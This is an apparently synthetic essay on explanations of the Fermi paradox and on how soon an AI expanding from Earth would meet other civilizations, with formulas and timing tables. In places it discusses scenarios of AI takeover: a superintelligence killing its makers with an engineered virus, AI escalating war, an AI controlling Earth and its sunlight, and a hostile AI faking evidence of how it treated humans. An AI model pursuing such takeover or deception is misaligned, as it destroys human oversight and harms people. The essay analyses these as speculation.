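The estimates so far assume that we see no other civilizations because expanding ones are rare or their light has not reached us. Other explanations of the Fermi paradox imply very different waiting times. If other civilizations never arise, destroy themselves or start late, a meeting is billions of years away or will never happen. If they are already nearby and we have failed to notice them, contact could come at any time. The timing would depend on their choices and on what leaves Earth, since they would have little or no distance left to cross.

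### Civilizations that destroy themselves

In 1998 Hanson coined the term "great filter" for whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilization. The filter could come early, for example if life rarely begins, or late, if civilizations like ours almost always fail. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is a late filter.

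Garrett argues that AI improves faster than a civilization can settle other planets, because AI mostly needs data and computing power, while engineers settling planets have to deal with energy, materials and the limits of the human body. A civilization will therefore probably build superintelligent AI decades or centuries before it can survive away from its home planet, and until then one disaster can end it. Garrett describes two such disasters. Rival groups could give AI systems control of weapons, and those systems could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A superintelligence could also kill its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus.

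Garrett concludes that a civilization sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the biological factors in the Drake equation, a detectable civilization appears in the galaxy about once a century. The galaxy would then contain one or two detectable civilizations at any time, and radio searches would be very unlikely to find them.

This explains why we hear no signals, but it doesn't explain as easily why nobody has settled the galaxy. At one civilization per century, the Milky Way would have produced 100 million over 10 billion years. If one in a million had escaped the filter, 100 would have been free to expand across the galaxy. By the star counts Hanson and colleagues use, the affectable universe holds roughly as many stars as 20 million Milky Ways. For an AI to meet nobody in that region, the filter would have to stop all of about two quadrillion civilizations.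 If one in a trillion got through, there would be about one expanding civilization for every 10,000 galaxies like ours, which is roughly the density in the grabby aliens model.

Garrett's two disasters also differ in whether the AI survives. A nuclear war could destroy the AI along with its makers, because an early AI depends on human industry, but a superintelligence that killed its makers would remain. Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, and takes the lack of galaxy-wide civilizations as more evidence for a filter. But this absence supports the filter only if the filter stops the machines too. Otherwise the machines would expand instead of their makers, and we should see them.

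An AI could also survive and choose to stay home. Sergey Popov proposed this in 2026 in the Russian periodical Troitsky Variant Science, and Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, discusses the idea in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Popov expects civilizations to delegate their most complex decisions to AI. If the main reasons for conquering the galaxy are prestige or romance, a rational AI would drop the project.

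Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on the AI's goals, and that nearly any long-term goal justifies a few backups. Let p be the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys everything in the home system, V the value the AI places on surviving, and c the cost of sending backups elsewhere. Sending them is worthwhile if

pV > c

Sending probes would take little energy. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of light speed, which needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light-years, and sending one probe to each would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about three seconds. The inequality is simplified, since backups only help if they work, and an AI might also fear that distant copies would become rivals. But Popov's explanation works only if nearly every AI refuses, and Ivliev's figures make that hard to believe.

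If Popov is right, the nearest neighbors could be very close. At Garrett's rate, about one star in 1,000 would have produced a civilization by now. If those civilizations' AIs usually survived, about ten stay-at-home AIs would exist within 100 light-years of Earth, the nearest perhaps 50 light-years away. An AI leaving Earth at 80% of light speed would reach the nearest one in about 60 years. If the filter destroys every civilization along with its AI, an expanding AI would have nobody to meet.

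### Expansion that does not show

Some civilizations may expand without visibly changing the space they hold. In the quiet expansionist model, they let life evolve inside their territory but stop any young civilization before it can rival them. We could then be living inside another civilization's territory, and an AI from Earth would meet that civilization when the AI became powerful enough to worry it.

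Supporters of this model suggest that expanders may stay quiet because a civilization spread thinly across many galaxies could find it easier to keep its parts aligned, or because they want to study young civilizations or hide from others that could be dangerous. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also raises the model's probability. In the grabby model, the number of civilizations like ours peaks at X = 1, where X is the expected number of frontiers that have reached any given place. If expanders let young civilizations evolve, the number keeps rising in proportion to X. At X = 100, a universe of quiet expanders would contain about 270 times as many civilizations like ours as the grabby model has at its peak. Under SIA, a starting probability of 1% for this quiet universe against the grabby one would rise to 73%.

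This result is as much a reason for caution as it is support. Nothing limits X in the quiet model, so the rule of reasoning always favors a larger X. The conclusion comes from that rule and not from any observation.

A common objection is that one rebellious faction could start building on a large scale, and everyone would see it. The reply is that the majority could hunt down a small faction, and that the first civilization in a region could enforce its policy for perhaps a billion light-years around without agreement from anyone farther away. Another worry is that a civilization that captures more starlight might expand faster and crowd out the quiet ones, but this would matter little if both kinds can already travel at close to the highest speed physics allows. The enforcement reply is reasonable for a single well-coordinated AI, but it makes the model very hard to test, because a civilization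 that prevents every visible exception looks the same as no civilization.

Quiet expanders set no deadline for new civilizations to appear, so they don't explain why we appeared so early, unless they later decide to stop new life from arising, for instance after meeting a hostile neighbor. The lack of an explanation counts against the quiet model only if we really are early, which depends on whether red dwarf planets can support advanced life.

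Ivliev's "quiet expansion filter" also predicts expansion that is hard to see, but it places nobody in our part of the galaxy. It centers on a threshold at which AI systems can run, repair and extend industry in space with little help from their home planet. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. After that, some civilizations would send out probes carrying archives, scientific instruments and genetic material. They would expand at low power, with limited copying and long periods of dormancy, because uncontrolled copying is dangerous and probes that serve as a backup don't have to be conspicuous.

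Such a civilization would still spread quickly, since probes moving at 1% of light speed would cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, less than 0.1% of its age. If each probe built two or three more on arrival, there could be a million to a billion of them within a few million years. We have found none in the Solar System, so Ivliev concludes that no old civilization in our part of the galaxy ever reached the threshold.

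The two parts of this argument are in tension. If probes are small, rare and mostly dormant, our failure to find them is weak evidence that they are absent until someone looks carefully. But Ivliev also argues that universal restraint is implausible because a single exception could fill the galaxy. By the same reasoning, a single noisy civilization could make expansion visible, so the claim that successful expansion is quiet also requires nearly every civilization to behave alike.

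If both halves of Ivliev's argument are right, our nearest neighbors are probably in other galaxies. A civilization could be hidden in our own galaxy only if it began within roughly the last 10 million years, and with six hard steps, about one civilization in 230 is that young. An empty sky would no longer be evidence against slow expanders in nearby galaxies, so the grabby model's median wait of about 0.8 Gyr (for six hard steps and 45% of space held) would apply at any expansion speed.

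### Hidden observers

Under the zoo hypothesis, other civilizations are even closer. John Ball proposed in 1973 that they know about us and could reach us, but have decided not to disturb us or reveal themselves. *Aliens on Earth* (2012) lists weaker versions, in which a few alien scientists study us discreetly, occasionally interfere, or treat the whole Earth as a laboratory.

The main argument for the zoo hypothesis is that it lets civilizations be common. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) puts the average age of rocky planets in the galaxy at about 7 billion years. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did on Earth, other civilizations have had an average head start of about 2.5 billion years. Yet nobody has taken over the Earth, or we would not have evolved here. Crawford thinks the answer may be "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", meaning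 that either others are hiding from us or there have been very few of them.

Hiding requires cooperation, however. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) points out that a single civilization could end the hiding by breaking the agreement. An early civilization might impose the rule on all later ones, but each successor would have to pass it on. In the simplified model of *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), a single galaxy-wide group forms only if all civilizations last much longer than a million years and begin close together in time. One very old civilization is not enough to unite the rest. Usually the galaxy splits into separate groups, and each could have its own policy on hiding.

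Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes*, replies to the objection that the zoo hypothesis requires many civilizations to cooperate. If the first civilization to arrive fills a region with probes, everyone there lives under one power, and no agreement is necessary. Earth could also lie in the territory of one group that happens to avoid contact. Control by one group answers the objection better than an alliance of equals does, and it makes the zoo hypothesis a version of quiet expansion. Crawford doubts that many civilizations would follow the same rules, and concludes that technological civilizations have probably been rare.

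*Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021), a paper mainly about the interstellar object that passed the Sun in 2017, raises a different objection. It argues that nearby civilizations would have noticed Earth's life with space telescopes long before humans appeared. They would have had plenty of time to send probes and nobody here to hide from, so the probes should have been in plain sight by the time we arrived. A zookeeper could have removed them or kept them small from the start, but would have needed a reason to go to that trouble over a planet of microbes.

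Baxter (2001), in *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, suggests that we live inside an artificial environment, perhaps a form of virtual reality, built to make the universe look empty. Baxter estimates from the energy needed to run the illusion that a civilization controlling a whole galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilization, but not one containing a connected human culture about 100 light-years across. Few scientists take the idea seriously, because an illusion good enough to fool every instrument would look exactly like an empty universe.

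Under Baxter's limit, the illusion should show flaws by the time the AI's territory is 100 light-years across. An AI expanding from Earth would reach that size in about 60 years at 80% of light speed, or 500 years at 10%. These dates hold only if the builders insist on a perfect simulation and let the AI keep expanding.

Under the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens deliberately leave us alone, contact happens when they choose it or when something from Earth breaks their rules. An AI that launched self-copying probes would strongly test their willingness to stay away. It might meet them within the Solar System if they guard only our planet, or at the nearest stars if they guard our whole region.

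### Hostile probes

The berserker hypothesis, named after Fred Saberhagen's novels, is that self-copying probes destroy civilizations soon after they appear. The astronomer David Brin noted in 1983 that it fits every fact about the silence without making any factor in the Drake equation small. Only one civilization would need to build such probes, because one set could police the whole galaxy after its makers had died.

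Our survival is the main evidence against the hypothesis that self-copying probes destroy other civilizations. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong calculated in 2013 that even probes that copy themselves slowly would very probably have reached and destroyed us by now. Supporters can answer that the probes wait for a trigger, such as radio signals or the first spacecraft to land on a particular moon. This explains why they have not attacked yet, but it requires them to ignore a planet whose life they could have detected for billions of years and then react quickly to its technology.

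If a probe is waiting for signs of a civilization, the date of contact depends on when we become detectable. If the nearest probe is 50 light-years away and travels at half the speed of light, our signal reaches it after 50 years and the probe arrives 100 years later. A probe inside the Solar System could act at once. An AI from Earth would probably be a target too, and its launches would be easier to detect than our radio signals.

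A milder version supposes that probes attack only each other. Copying errors would eventually create probes that treat the others as raw material, and these predators would keep the total too low for us to notice. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with equations that ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. In their basic form, with x ordinary probes and y predators,

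dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Ordinary probes multiply at a rate α, and predator probes eat them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet. Predators increase by eating, at a rate set by δ, and otherwise die off at a rate γ. They begin to decline when the number of ordinary probes, x, falls below γ/δ, so they starve before they can eat all their prey.

Forgan ran a version of this on a network of stars and let both kinds of probe travel between them. The populations usually settled into a balance with large numbers of ordinary probes, which sometimes outnumbered the predators. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) reaches the same conclusion with a separate model. Predators therefore can't explain why we see no probes. If any such population existed in our galaxy, an AI that sent out probes would soon run into it.

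### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that old civilizations have already expanded and are now dormant. They call this aestivation, the term for animals that sleep through a hot summer. It rests on a law of physics called Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information requires at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is a constant of nature and T is the temperature of whatever receives the waste heat. Computers can avoid most erasures by running their calculations in reversible steps, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors.

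The coldest natural place to dump heat will eventually be the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. It cools as the universe expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 3 × 10^(−30) degrees. Each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. The mass of the Earth, fully converted into energy, would then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now. A dormant civilization might wake sooner, after about 270 billion years, because by then quantum effects would cause more memory errors than heat does.

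So a civilization that cares about computation should expand quickly, take the matter it wants and then wait. The hypothesis assumes that such civilizations arose long before us, can control large regions, can settle internal disagreements and can hold their territory against others. It also assumes that at least some choose to wait, and that waiting is nearly invisible.

A waiting civilization could be visible if it tried to save all the matter it could. Colliding galaxies lose matter into deep space, and a civilization that valued dark matter might try to prevent that loss. Steering one galaxy out of the way over a billion years would take about as much power as 500 trillion Suns produce. Astronomers have seen nothing like this, so any waiting civilizations nearby must care mainly about ordinary matter or about their own neighborhood. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest looking for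 places where natural processes waste less matter than expected.

The objection in Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, is that a civilization doesn't have to dump its waste heat into the background radiation. Suppose it has two bodies of matter at different temperatures. Heat flowing from the hotter to the colder one can drive an engine, the engine can erase bits, and the disorder from the erased bits can go into the colder body. This works until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits the civilization can erase is

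(S_max − S) / ln 2

where S is the disorder, or entropy, of its matter now and S_max is the most that matter could hold with the same energy. The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in the formula, so waiting gains nothing.

Today's universe is full of hot stars and cold gas, and a civilization could use the temperature differences between them. Even after its own matter had reached a uniform temperature, it could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated box and use that as its cold body. Waiting helps only once a civilization has taken all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling universe gives civilizations an extra reason to take territory now. They caution that their model treats the background radiation as infinite, and that a more realistic treatment might undermine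 both their argument and the original one.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković had already conceded that ordered matter could be used to erase bits. They doubted that much of it existed naturally, but the reply is convincing because the stars alone are a large supply. Without the enormous gain in computation from waiting, a civilization that wants to compute would collect matter now. We should therefore treat it as an ordinary expander and use the earlier models' estimates of the time before a meeting.

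If the aestivation hypothesis is correct, sleeping civilizations would leave automatic systems behind to protect their resources. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that these systems might, for example, enforce a ban on self-copying probes. An AI from Earth could therefore encounter them as soon as it tried to leave, hundreds of billions of years before the civilizations woke up.

### Searching for others near Earth

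Telescopes are a poor way to test whether another civilization is already here. Surveys such as G-HAT look for waste heat, but hidden or sleeping civilizations would give off very little. Searching the Solar System is a better test, and it can also find traces of civilizations that died out long ago.

Crawford uses a deliberately optimistic example to compare the number of civilizations that exist now with the number that have ever existed. Suppose one technological civilization appears in the galaxy each year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist now, or one for every 100 million stars, and the nearest would probably be thousands of light-years away. Radio searches could easily miss them. But over the galaxy's history there would have been about 10 billion, or one for every ten stars. If even a tiny share of them had sent something here in the past 4.5 billion years, it might still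 be in the Solar System.

Probes could survive for long periods on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner proposed in 2013 that researchers check spacecraft images of the Moon for them. Ivliev describes such searches as underdeveloped, and Crawford still lists them as something scientists should start doing. The lack of artifacts so far is therefore weak evidence that no probes are here. If existing surveys would have spotted 1% of the probes that might be here, finding none lowers the odds of a hidden probe by only 1%.

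*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) separates testable versions of the zoo hypothesis from untestable ones. A thorough search could be evidence against observers who leave small, inactive machines behind, but it could never rule out observers who remove every trace.

Crawford describes evidence that even civilizations that hide carefully might be unable to remove. Any civilization that works in space produces debris, whether or not it leaves its own planetary system. Starlight pushes the smallest fragments, around a thousandth of a millimeter across, into interstellar space. Some would drift into the Solar System and settle in lunar dust. These fragments are called Arkhipov particles, after the scientist who first suggested looking for them. Finding specks of unusual alloys in lunar soil would suggest that civilizations have been common in the galaxy,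 but would not show whether any still exist.

Sending a message is another possible test of the zoo hypothesis. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) proposes signals designed for observers who are already watching us. An earlier project posted an invitation to aliens on a website, which assumed that they could read our internet. Many people oppose sending messages because a message could reveal our position to someone dangerous, but this objection is weaker if the intended readers already know where we are. A reply would settle the question, but we would learn little from silence, since under the hypothesis the observers have decided not to answer.

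Observing other planets could also help. Finding many with rich life and none with technology would fit hidden civilizations, but it would fit a late great filter equally well. Crawford does not think unexplained objects in our skies are good evidence either. Their link to aliens is an assumption without persuasive evidence, and regular visits would imply a crowded galaxy, for which there is no other support.

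If we found a working alien probe, contact would be possible immediately. A probe that stopped working a billion years ago would show only that someone once crossed interstellar space, and its builders might be extinct. It would still rule out that we are the first civilization in this part of the galaxy, and it would make every explanation based on civilizations being extremely rare much less likely.

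The table gives the wait for an AI that tries to expand from Earth.

| Explanation | Where the others are | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| Life or intelligence is extremely rare | Absent or very far away | Many billions of years, or never |
| Expanding civilizations set a deadline, and their light has not arrived | Other galaxies | About 200 million to 2 billion years |
| Every civilization destroys itself, along with its AI | Extinct | Never |
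| AI replaces its makers and expands | Wherever its frontier has reached | Same as for other expanders |
| AI survives but stays home | Their home systems | About 60 to 500 years, if they are as common as Garrett's figures imply |
| Quiet expansionists hold our region | Here or nearby | Any time, probably once the AI looks like a rival |
| Quiet AI-run industry that has not reached us | Probably other galaxies | Median about 0.8 billion years, with six hard steps and 45% of space held |
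| Zoo | Here or nearby | Any time the keepers choose, or when the AI breaks their rules |
| Planetarium | Outside the illusion | About 60 to 500 years, if Baxter's limit holds |
| Berserkers | Here or at nearby stars | Any time, from immediately to a few centuries |
| Aestivation | Dormant, with guards on watch | Any time for the guards, 270 billion to 1.4 trillion years for their owners |

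## How soon anything from outside could reach Earth

Most published estimates give the date when the frontier of an AI expanding from Earth would meet another civilization's frontier. That meeting would happen hundreds of millions of light-years from Earth. For people still living on Earth, a signal from the other civilization, the meeting, the news of it and an arrival at Earth would be separate events, often hundreds of millions of years apart.

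### One meeting, worked through

Suppose an AI from Earth and another civilization both start expanding today at half the speed of light, and their frontiers meet after 1 Gyr. Hanson and colleagues treat clock time as proportional to the cube of conformal time, so we can convert the wait into conformal time, add up the travel times, and cube the total to convert it back to years.

Let today's conformal time be 1, which corresponds to 13.787 Gyr after the Big Bang. The meeting happens at 14.787 Gyr, so its conformal time is

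(14.787 / 13.787)^(1/3) = 1.0236

Two frontiers each moving toward the other at half the speed of light close the gap between them at the speed of light. The gap is therefore the distance light covers in 0.0236 units of conformal time, or about 0.98 billion light-years.

- **First light.** The neighbor's light has to cross the whole gap, so it reaches Earth at 1.0236. Since 13.787 × 1.0236³ = 14.79, the wait is 1.0 Gyr.
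- **News of the meeting.** The news leaves the halfway point at 1.0236 and needs another 0.0118 to reach Earth, arriving at 1.0354. Since 13.787 × 1.0354³ = 15.30, the wait is 1.5 Gyr.
- **Arrival.** At half the speed of light, a fleet that nobody stops needs 0.0472 to cross the gap. Since 13.787 × 1.0472³ = 15.83, the wait is 2.05 Gyr.

The AI sees the neighbor earlier from its own frontier, after about 0.66 Gyr, but anyone on Earth would learn of it no sooner, because a message from the frontier would arrive together with the neighbor's light. That first light reaches Earth on the same date that the frontiers meet only because both frontiers move at half the speed of light.

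The cube rule leaves out the recent acceleration of cosmic expansion. When space expands faster, a craft covers less comoving distance each year, so every journey takes longer. The table compares the dates for the same 0.98 Gly gap.

| Event | Cube rule | Universe growing as t^0.9 | Standard cosmological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First light reaches Earth, and the frontiers meet | 1.00 Gyr | 1.01 Gyr | 1.01 Gyr |
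| News of the meeting reaches Earth | 1.52 Gyr | 1.54 Gyr | 1.54 Gyr |
| Unopposed fleet reaches Earth | 2.05 Gyr | 2.08 Gyr | 2.10 Gyr |

The correction is only about 50 million years here, but it grows with distance.

### Converting other meeting dates

If the two frontiers move at the same speed, the neighbor's unopposed arrival at Earth would be twice as far in the future, in conformal time, as the meeting. This follows from the midpoint rule that Hanson and colleagues use to calculate the meeting, and it holds no matter when the neighbor began expanding. If the neighbor began earlier, its light reaches Earth sooner, but a given meeting date still implies the same arrival date.

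News of a meeting reaches Earth after 1 + v times the conformal wait for the meeting itself, where v is the frontiers' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The table uses the cube rule and assumes frontiers moving at half the speed of light.

| Frontiers meet after | News reaches Earth after | Unopposed arrival at Earth after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million years | 300 million years | 400 million years |
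| 500 million years | 750 million years | 1.0 Gyr |
| 1 Gyr | 1.5 Gyr | 2.05 Gyr |
| 2 Gyr | 3.1 Gyr | 4.2 Gyr |

The published range of 200 million to 2 billion years until a meeting therefore becomes roughly 400 million to 4 billion years until an arrival at Earth. Using the standard cosmological model changes the last arrival time in the table from 4.2 to 4.3 billion years.

Faster frontiers would give Earth less warning. If both moved at 99% of the speed of light and met after 1 billion years, news of the meeting would reach Earth only about 11 million years before the fleet could.

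Two expanding civilizations could meet without either ever reaching the other's home. Light leaving Earth now can never cover more than 16.5 Gly, so a frontier moving at half the speed of light can never cover more than about 8.3 Gly. Two such frontiers can meet if they start up to 16.5 Gly apart, but neither can reach the other's home if they start more than about 8.3 Gly apart. If the frontiers take more than about 12 Gyr to meet, the neighbor's frontier can never reach Earth.

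Sparse universes can produce very long waits of this kind. In the world that Cook weights most heavily for someone who cares about totals, frontiers move at 85% of the speed of light. If a civilization began today and its light reached Earth after the median wait of 20 Gyr, its frontier would arrive about 29 Gyr from now.

### How early could it happen?

In the simulation by Hanson and colleagues, the 1st-percentile wait to meet another expanding civilization is 19 million years with n = 6 and 6 million years with n = 12. If nobody expands outward from Earth, these waits imply that the other civilization would arrive after about 38 million and 12 million years, respectively.

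These figures probably overstate the danger for Earth, because they include civilizations that could already see a neighbor when they began, whereas we see none. If a frontier expanding at half the speed of light is not yet visible to us but will reach Earth within 38 million years, it must have started less than 38 million light-years away and no more than 38 million years ago. Very few civilizations would meet both conditions.

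With n = 6 and other civilizations holding 45% of space today, the bubble formula gives about a 1% chance of meeting one within 19 million years, before accounting for what we see in the sky. If we could be certain that no expanding civilization was visible, the chance would fall to about one in 50 million for expansion at half the speed of light and one in 3 million at 80%. Real surveys are far from complete, so the true chance lies between these values and 1%.

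Cook calculated that, in the world that best fits the evidence under SIA, light from a grabby civilization has about a one in twenty million chance of reaching Earth within the next century. This agrees with Cook's median wait of 1.5 Gyr, since an event with that median wait and a constant rate would have about the same chance in any given century.

Cook's figure assumes that no such light is reaching us already. If astronomers have missed civilizations that are already visible, a better telescope could find one much sooner, though this would not change when its frontier could reach Earth. Cook thinks such a discovery is the more likely way for us to learn of one in the near future.

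If grabby civilizations are hiding, the empty sky is little evidence that none are close, and one could be almost here. In this case, Cook's median estimate of the chance that a grabby civilization reaches Earth within 1,000 years is about one in 400,000. It uses SIA and the starting guesses most favorable to alien life, so it is closer to an upper estimate than a central one.

### Compared with human history and Earth's future

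Our species is about 300,000 years old. The earlier of the two 1st-percentile arrival times, 12 million years, is 40 times as long, and the 2.05 billion years in the worked example is nearly 7,000 times as long. If the rate behind Cook's century figure stayed constant, the chance of seeing a grabby civilization in the next 300,000 years would be roughly one in 7,000.

Earth will stay habitable for complex life for only about another 1.1 billion years, a limit that Hanson and colleagues take from Ozaki and Reinhard's work on how long the atmosphere will keep its oxygen. In the worked example, the neighbor's first light reaches Earth about 100 million years before habitability ends. News of the meeting arrives 400 million years after habitability ends, and the fleet arrives nearly a billion years after.

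For an unopposed frontier to reach Earth within 1.1 Gyr, the meeting would have to happen within about 540 million years. With n = 6 and 45% of space held today, the chance that a frontier would arrive in time is about 35% if frontiers move at nearly the speed of light, because we then learn almost nothing from an empty sky. If we are sure that the sky is empty, the chance is 8% at 80% of the speed of light and 1% at half the speed of light.

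The 1.1 Gyr limit applies only if nobody intervenes. An AI able to take Mercury apart and surround the Sun with collectors could also shade Earth partly or completely. How long people could live on Earth would then depend on what the AI did with the sunlight, which it would probably decide long before anyone from outside could influence the decision.

### Why a meeting might not stop the AI

The models include no event in which another civilization could restrain the AI, even when the two meet. Hanson and colleagues leave open what happens on contact, and their assumption that frontiers stop where they touch is only for illustration.

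Olson assumes that once a civilization has filled a region, nobody empties or retakes it. That is reasonable for calculating how much space is full, since a galaxy is equally full whoever holds it. But we can't use it to work out whether the AI would still control Earth after the frontiers met.

Distance protects the AI in any case. In the worked example, the AI holds a sphere about 0.49 Gly in radius at contact, containing roughly a million galaxies at the density that Hanson and colleagues use. The neighbor has touched only one point on the sphere's surface. If the border holds, nobody reaches Earth. If the neighbor fights its way inward at half its former speed, it reaches Earth after about 3.1 Gyr instead of 2.05.

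Expansion from Earth can therefore delay the arrival of another civilization. If the AI stayed home, nothing would slow the neighbor's frontier on its way to the Solar System. If the AI expanded, its defended territory would lie between the neighbor and Earth, and the people at the center would be the last to meet outsiders.

Weapons can move faster than frontiers, which stop to build and refuel. A craft sent straight to Earth could arrive before the frontier, though never before the first light from the neighbor. If one side triggered a destructive change in the vacuum at the meeting point, it would reach Earth without warning, together with the news of the meeting, after 1.5 Gyr in the worked example.

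Cook models interactions between civilizations only in simple cases, meant to show how those interactions would change the weight a decision-maker gives to different worlds. In the conflict case, every expanding civilization fights for the whole region that light from Earth can still reach. Each wins with a probability proportional to the volume it holds. The winner gets all the territory it could have reached without rivals, and the others lose everything.

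Under this rule, the AI's chances depend on how crowded the universe is. In Cook's best-fitting world, a civilization from Earth would end up with about 0.1% of the reachable region, and 62% of the other expanding civilizations would be larger. If others held the rest of the region, the AI would win about one time in a thousand. In the sparser world that someone who cares about totals would weight most heavily, Earth's civilization would hold 31% of the region and the AI would win about a third of the time.

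In Cook's trade case, a civilization gives up some resources when another civilization can produce more of what it values in return. The amount of possible trade grows with the space that others hold. Neither case includes dates, distances or borders. They can show why it might matter who else exists, but they don't predict when a conflict would reach Earth or whether the outcome would be better for people there.

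### A message could arrive sooner

A message travels at light speed, and its sender doesn't need to expand. If a quiet civilization sent one thousands or millions of years ago, it could reach Earth at any time. Assuming only that we are not inside a grabby civilization's territory, Cook is about 80% confident under SIA that at least one other civilization at our stage has arisen close enough and early enough for its light to have reached us. If we also assume that no grabby civilization is visible, the figure falls to about 50%. The civilization at our stage could be billions of light-years away, and it may have died out long ago.

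A quiet civilization in our own galaxy is much less likely, because it would require a very high ratio R of quiet to grabby civilizations. If there is one, its message would take at most about 100,000 years to reach Earth. A reply to a message from Earth would take twice the one-way travel time, or 2,000 years for a civilization 1,000 light-years away.

In Fred Hoyle's novel *A for Andromeda*, astronomers receive a message with instructions for building a computer and a program to run on it. The computer then creates an intelligent creature and advanced weapons. An expanding civilization could send a similar message to harm planets its frontier has not reached.

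Critics of this idea point out that a civilization using a modest share of a galaxy's energy could broadcast a signal visible across the observable universe, and astronomers have found none. Supporters reply that a careful sender might want only civilizations with advanced computers to notice the message. If people had received it in 1932, when Karl Jansky detected the first radio signals from space, they would have had decades to study the alien program before they could run it.

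A rough 2022 estimate puts the chance that such a message destroys humanity in the next 1,000 years at 0.1% to 0.2%. It assumes a 99% chance that at least one of the objections makes the risk minimal, and a 10% to 20% chance of extinction if none does. Its author calls the figure highly uncertain, and it depends mostly on the 99% guess. The estimate is also far higher than Cook's estimates for newly arriving light, so it makes sense only if a sender is already within range and has deliberately made its message hard to notice.

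If an AI already controlled Earth, the AI would probably decide whether to run a program from outside. It would have an obvious reason to distrust another civilization's software, but it might overestimate its ability to contain that software.

### Hidden powers and an AI that expects to meet others

Contact could also come quickly if aliens are already here, as the zoo and quiet-expansion hypotheses suggest. The date would depend on when they chose to reveal themselves, so the models above can't estimate it.

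Other civilizations could also affect humans before any signal or visitor arrives, if an AI changes its behavior because it expects to meet them. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that even an AI with goals hostile to ours might keep humanity alive, because killing us is irreversible and could make it look dangerous to civilizations it meets later. The AI would only need to think that other civilizations might exist, so this effect could begin as soon as it considered the question.

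The long delay before anyone could observe the AI's behavior weakens this incentive. In the worked example, light leaving Earth today would not reach the neighbor's frontier for another 0.66 Gyr. The AI would have to care about consequences that far in the future, and would need some way to prove how it had treated people. The essay acknowledges that faking the evidence might take fewer resources than keeping humans well, and that "preserved" people might live in conditions they would not consider worth living in. It offers the argument as a possible temporary reprieve and warns against relying on it.

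The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a related idea, that the preferences of advanced civilizations may form norms that our AIs should follow. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that this idea depends on poorly supported assumptions, including that AIs and aliens would come to think alike. An AI that doubted those assumptions would have less reason to change its behavior in advance.

### Earliest and typical dates

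The table combines these estimates. The earliest dates for the meeting and what follows it are the simulation's 1st percentiles, and an empty sky makes dates that early much less likely. The dates for news assume frontiers moving at half the speed of light, except the 10 million years, which assumes n = 12 and three-quarters of the speed of light.

| Event | Earliest | Typical | Never, if |
|---|---|---|---|
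| An AI treats humans differently because it expects to meet others | As soon as it considers the question | No estimate | It expects to meet nobody, or doesn't care what they think |
| A hidden power near Earth reveals itself | Any time | No estimate | Nobody is here, or they stay hidden |
| A message arrives from a quiet civilization | Any time | No estimate | Nobody within range has sent one |
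| Light from an expanding civilization reaches Earth | Any time, with a chance of about one in 20 million in the next century | Median 1.5 Gyr in Cook's best-fitting world | No such civilization begins close enough |
| The AI's frontier meets another | 6 to 19 million years | 200 million to 2 billion years | The AI stays home, or nobody is within reach (about 85% likely under SSA with Cook's middle starting guesses) |
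| News of the meeting reaches Earth | 10 to 29 million years | 300 million to 3 billion years | The meeting is more than about 19 Gyr away |
| The other civilization's frontier reaches Earth | 12 to 38 million years | 400 million to 4 billion years | The AI holds its border, or the meeting is more than about 12 Gyr away |
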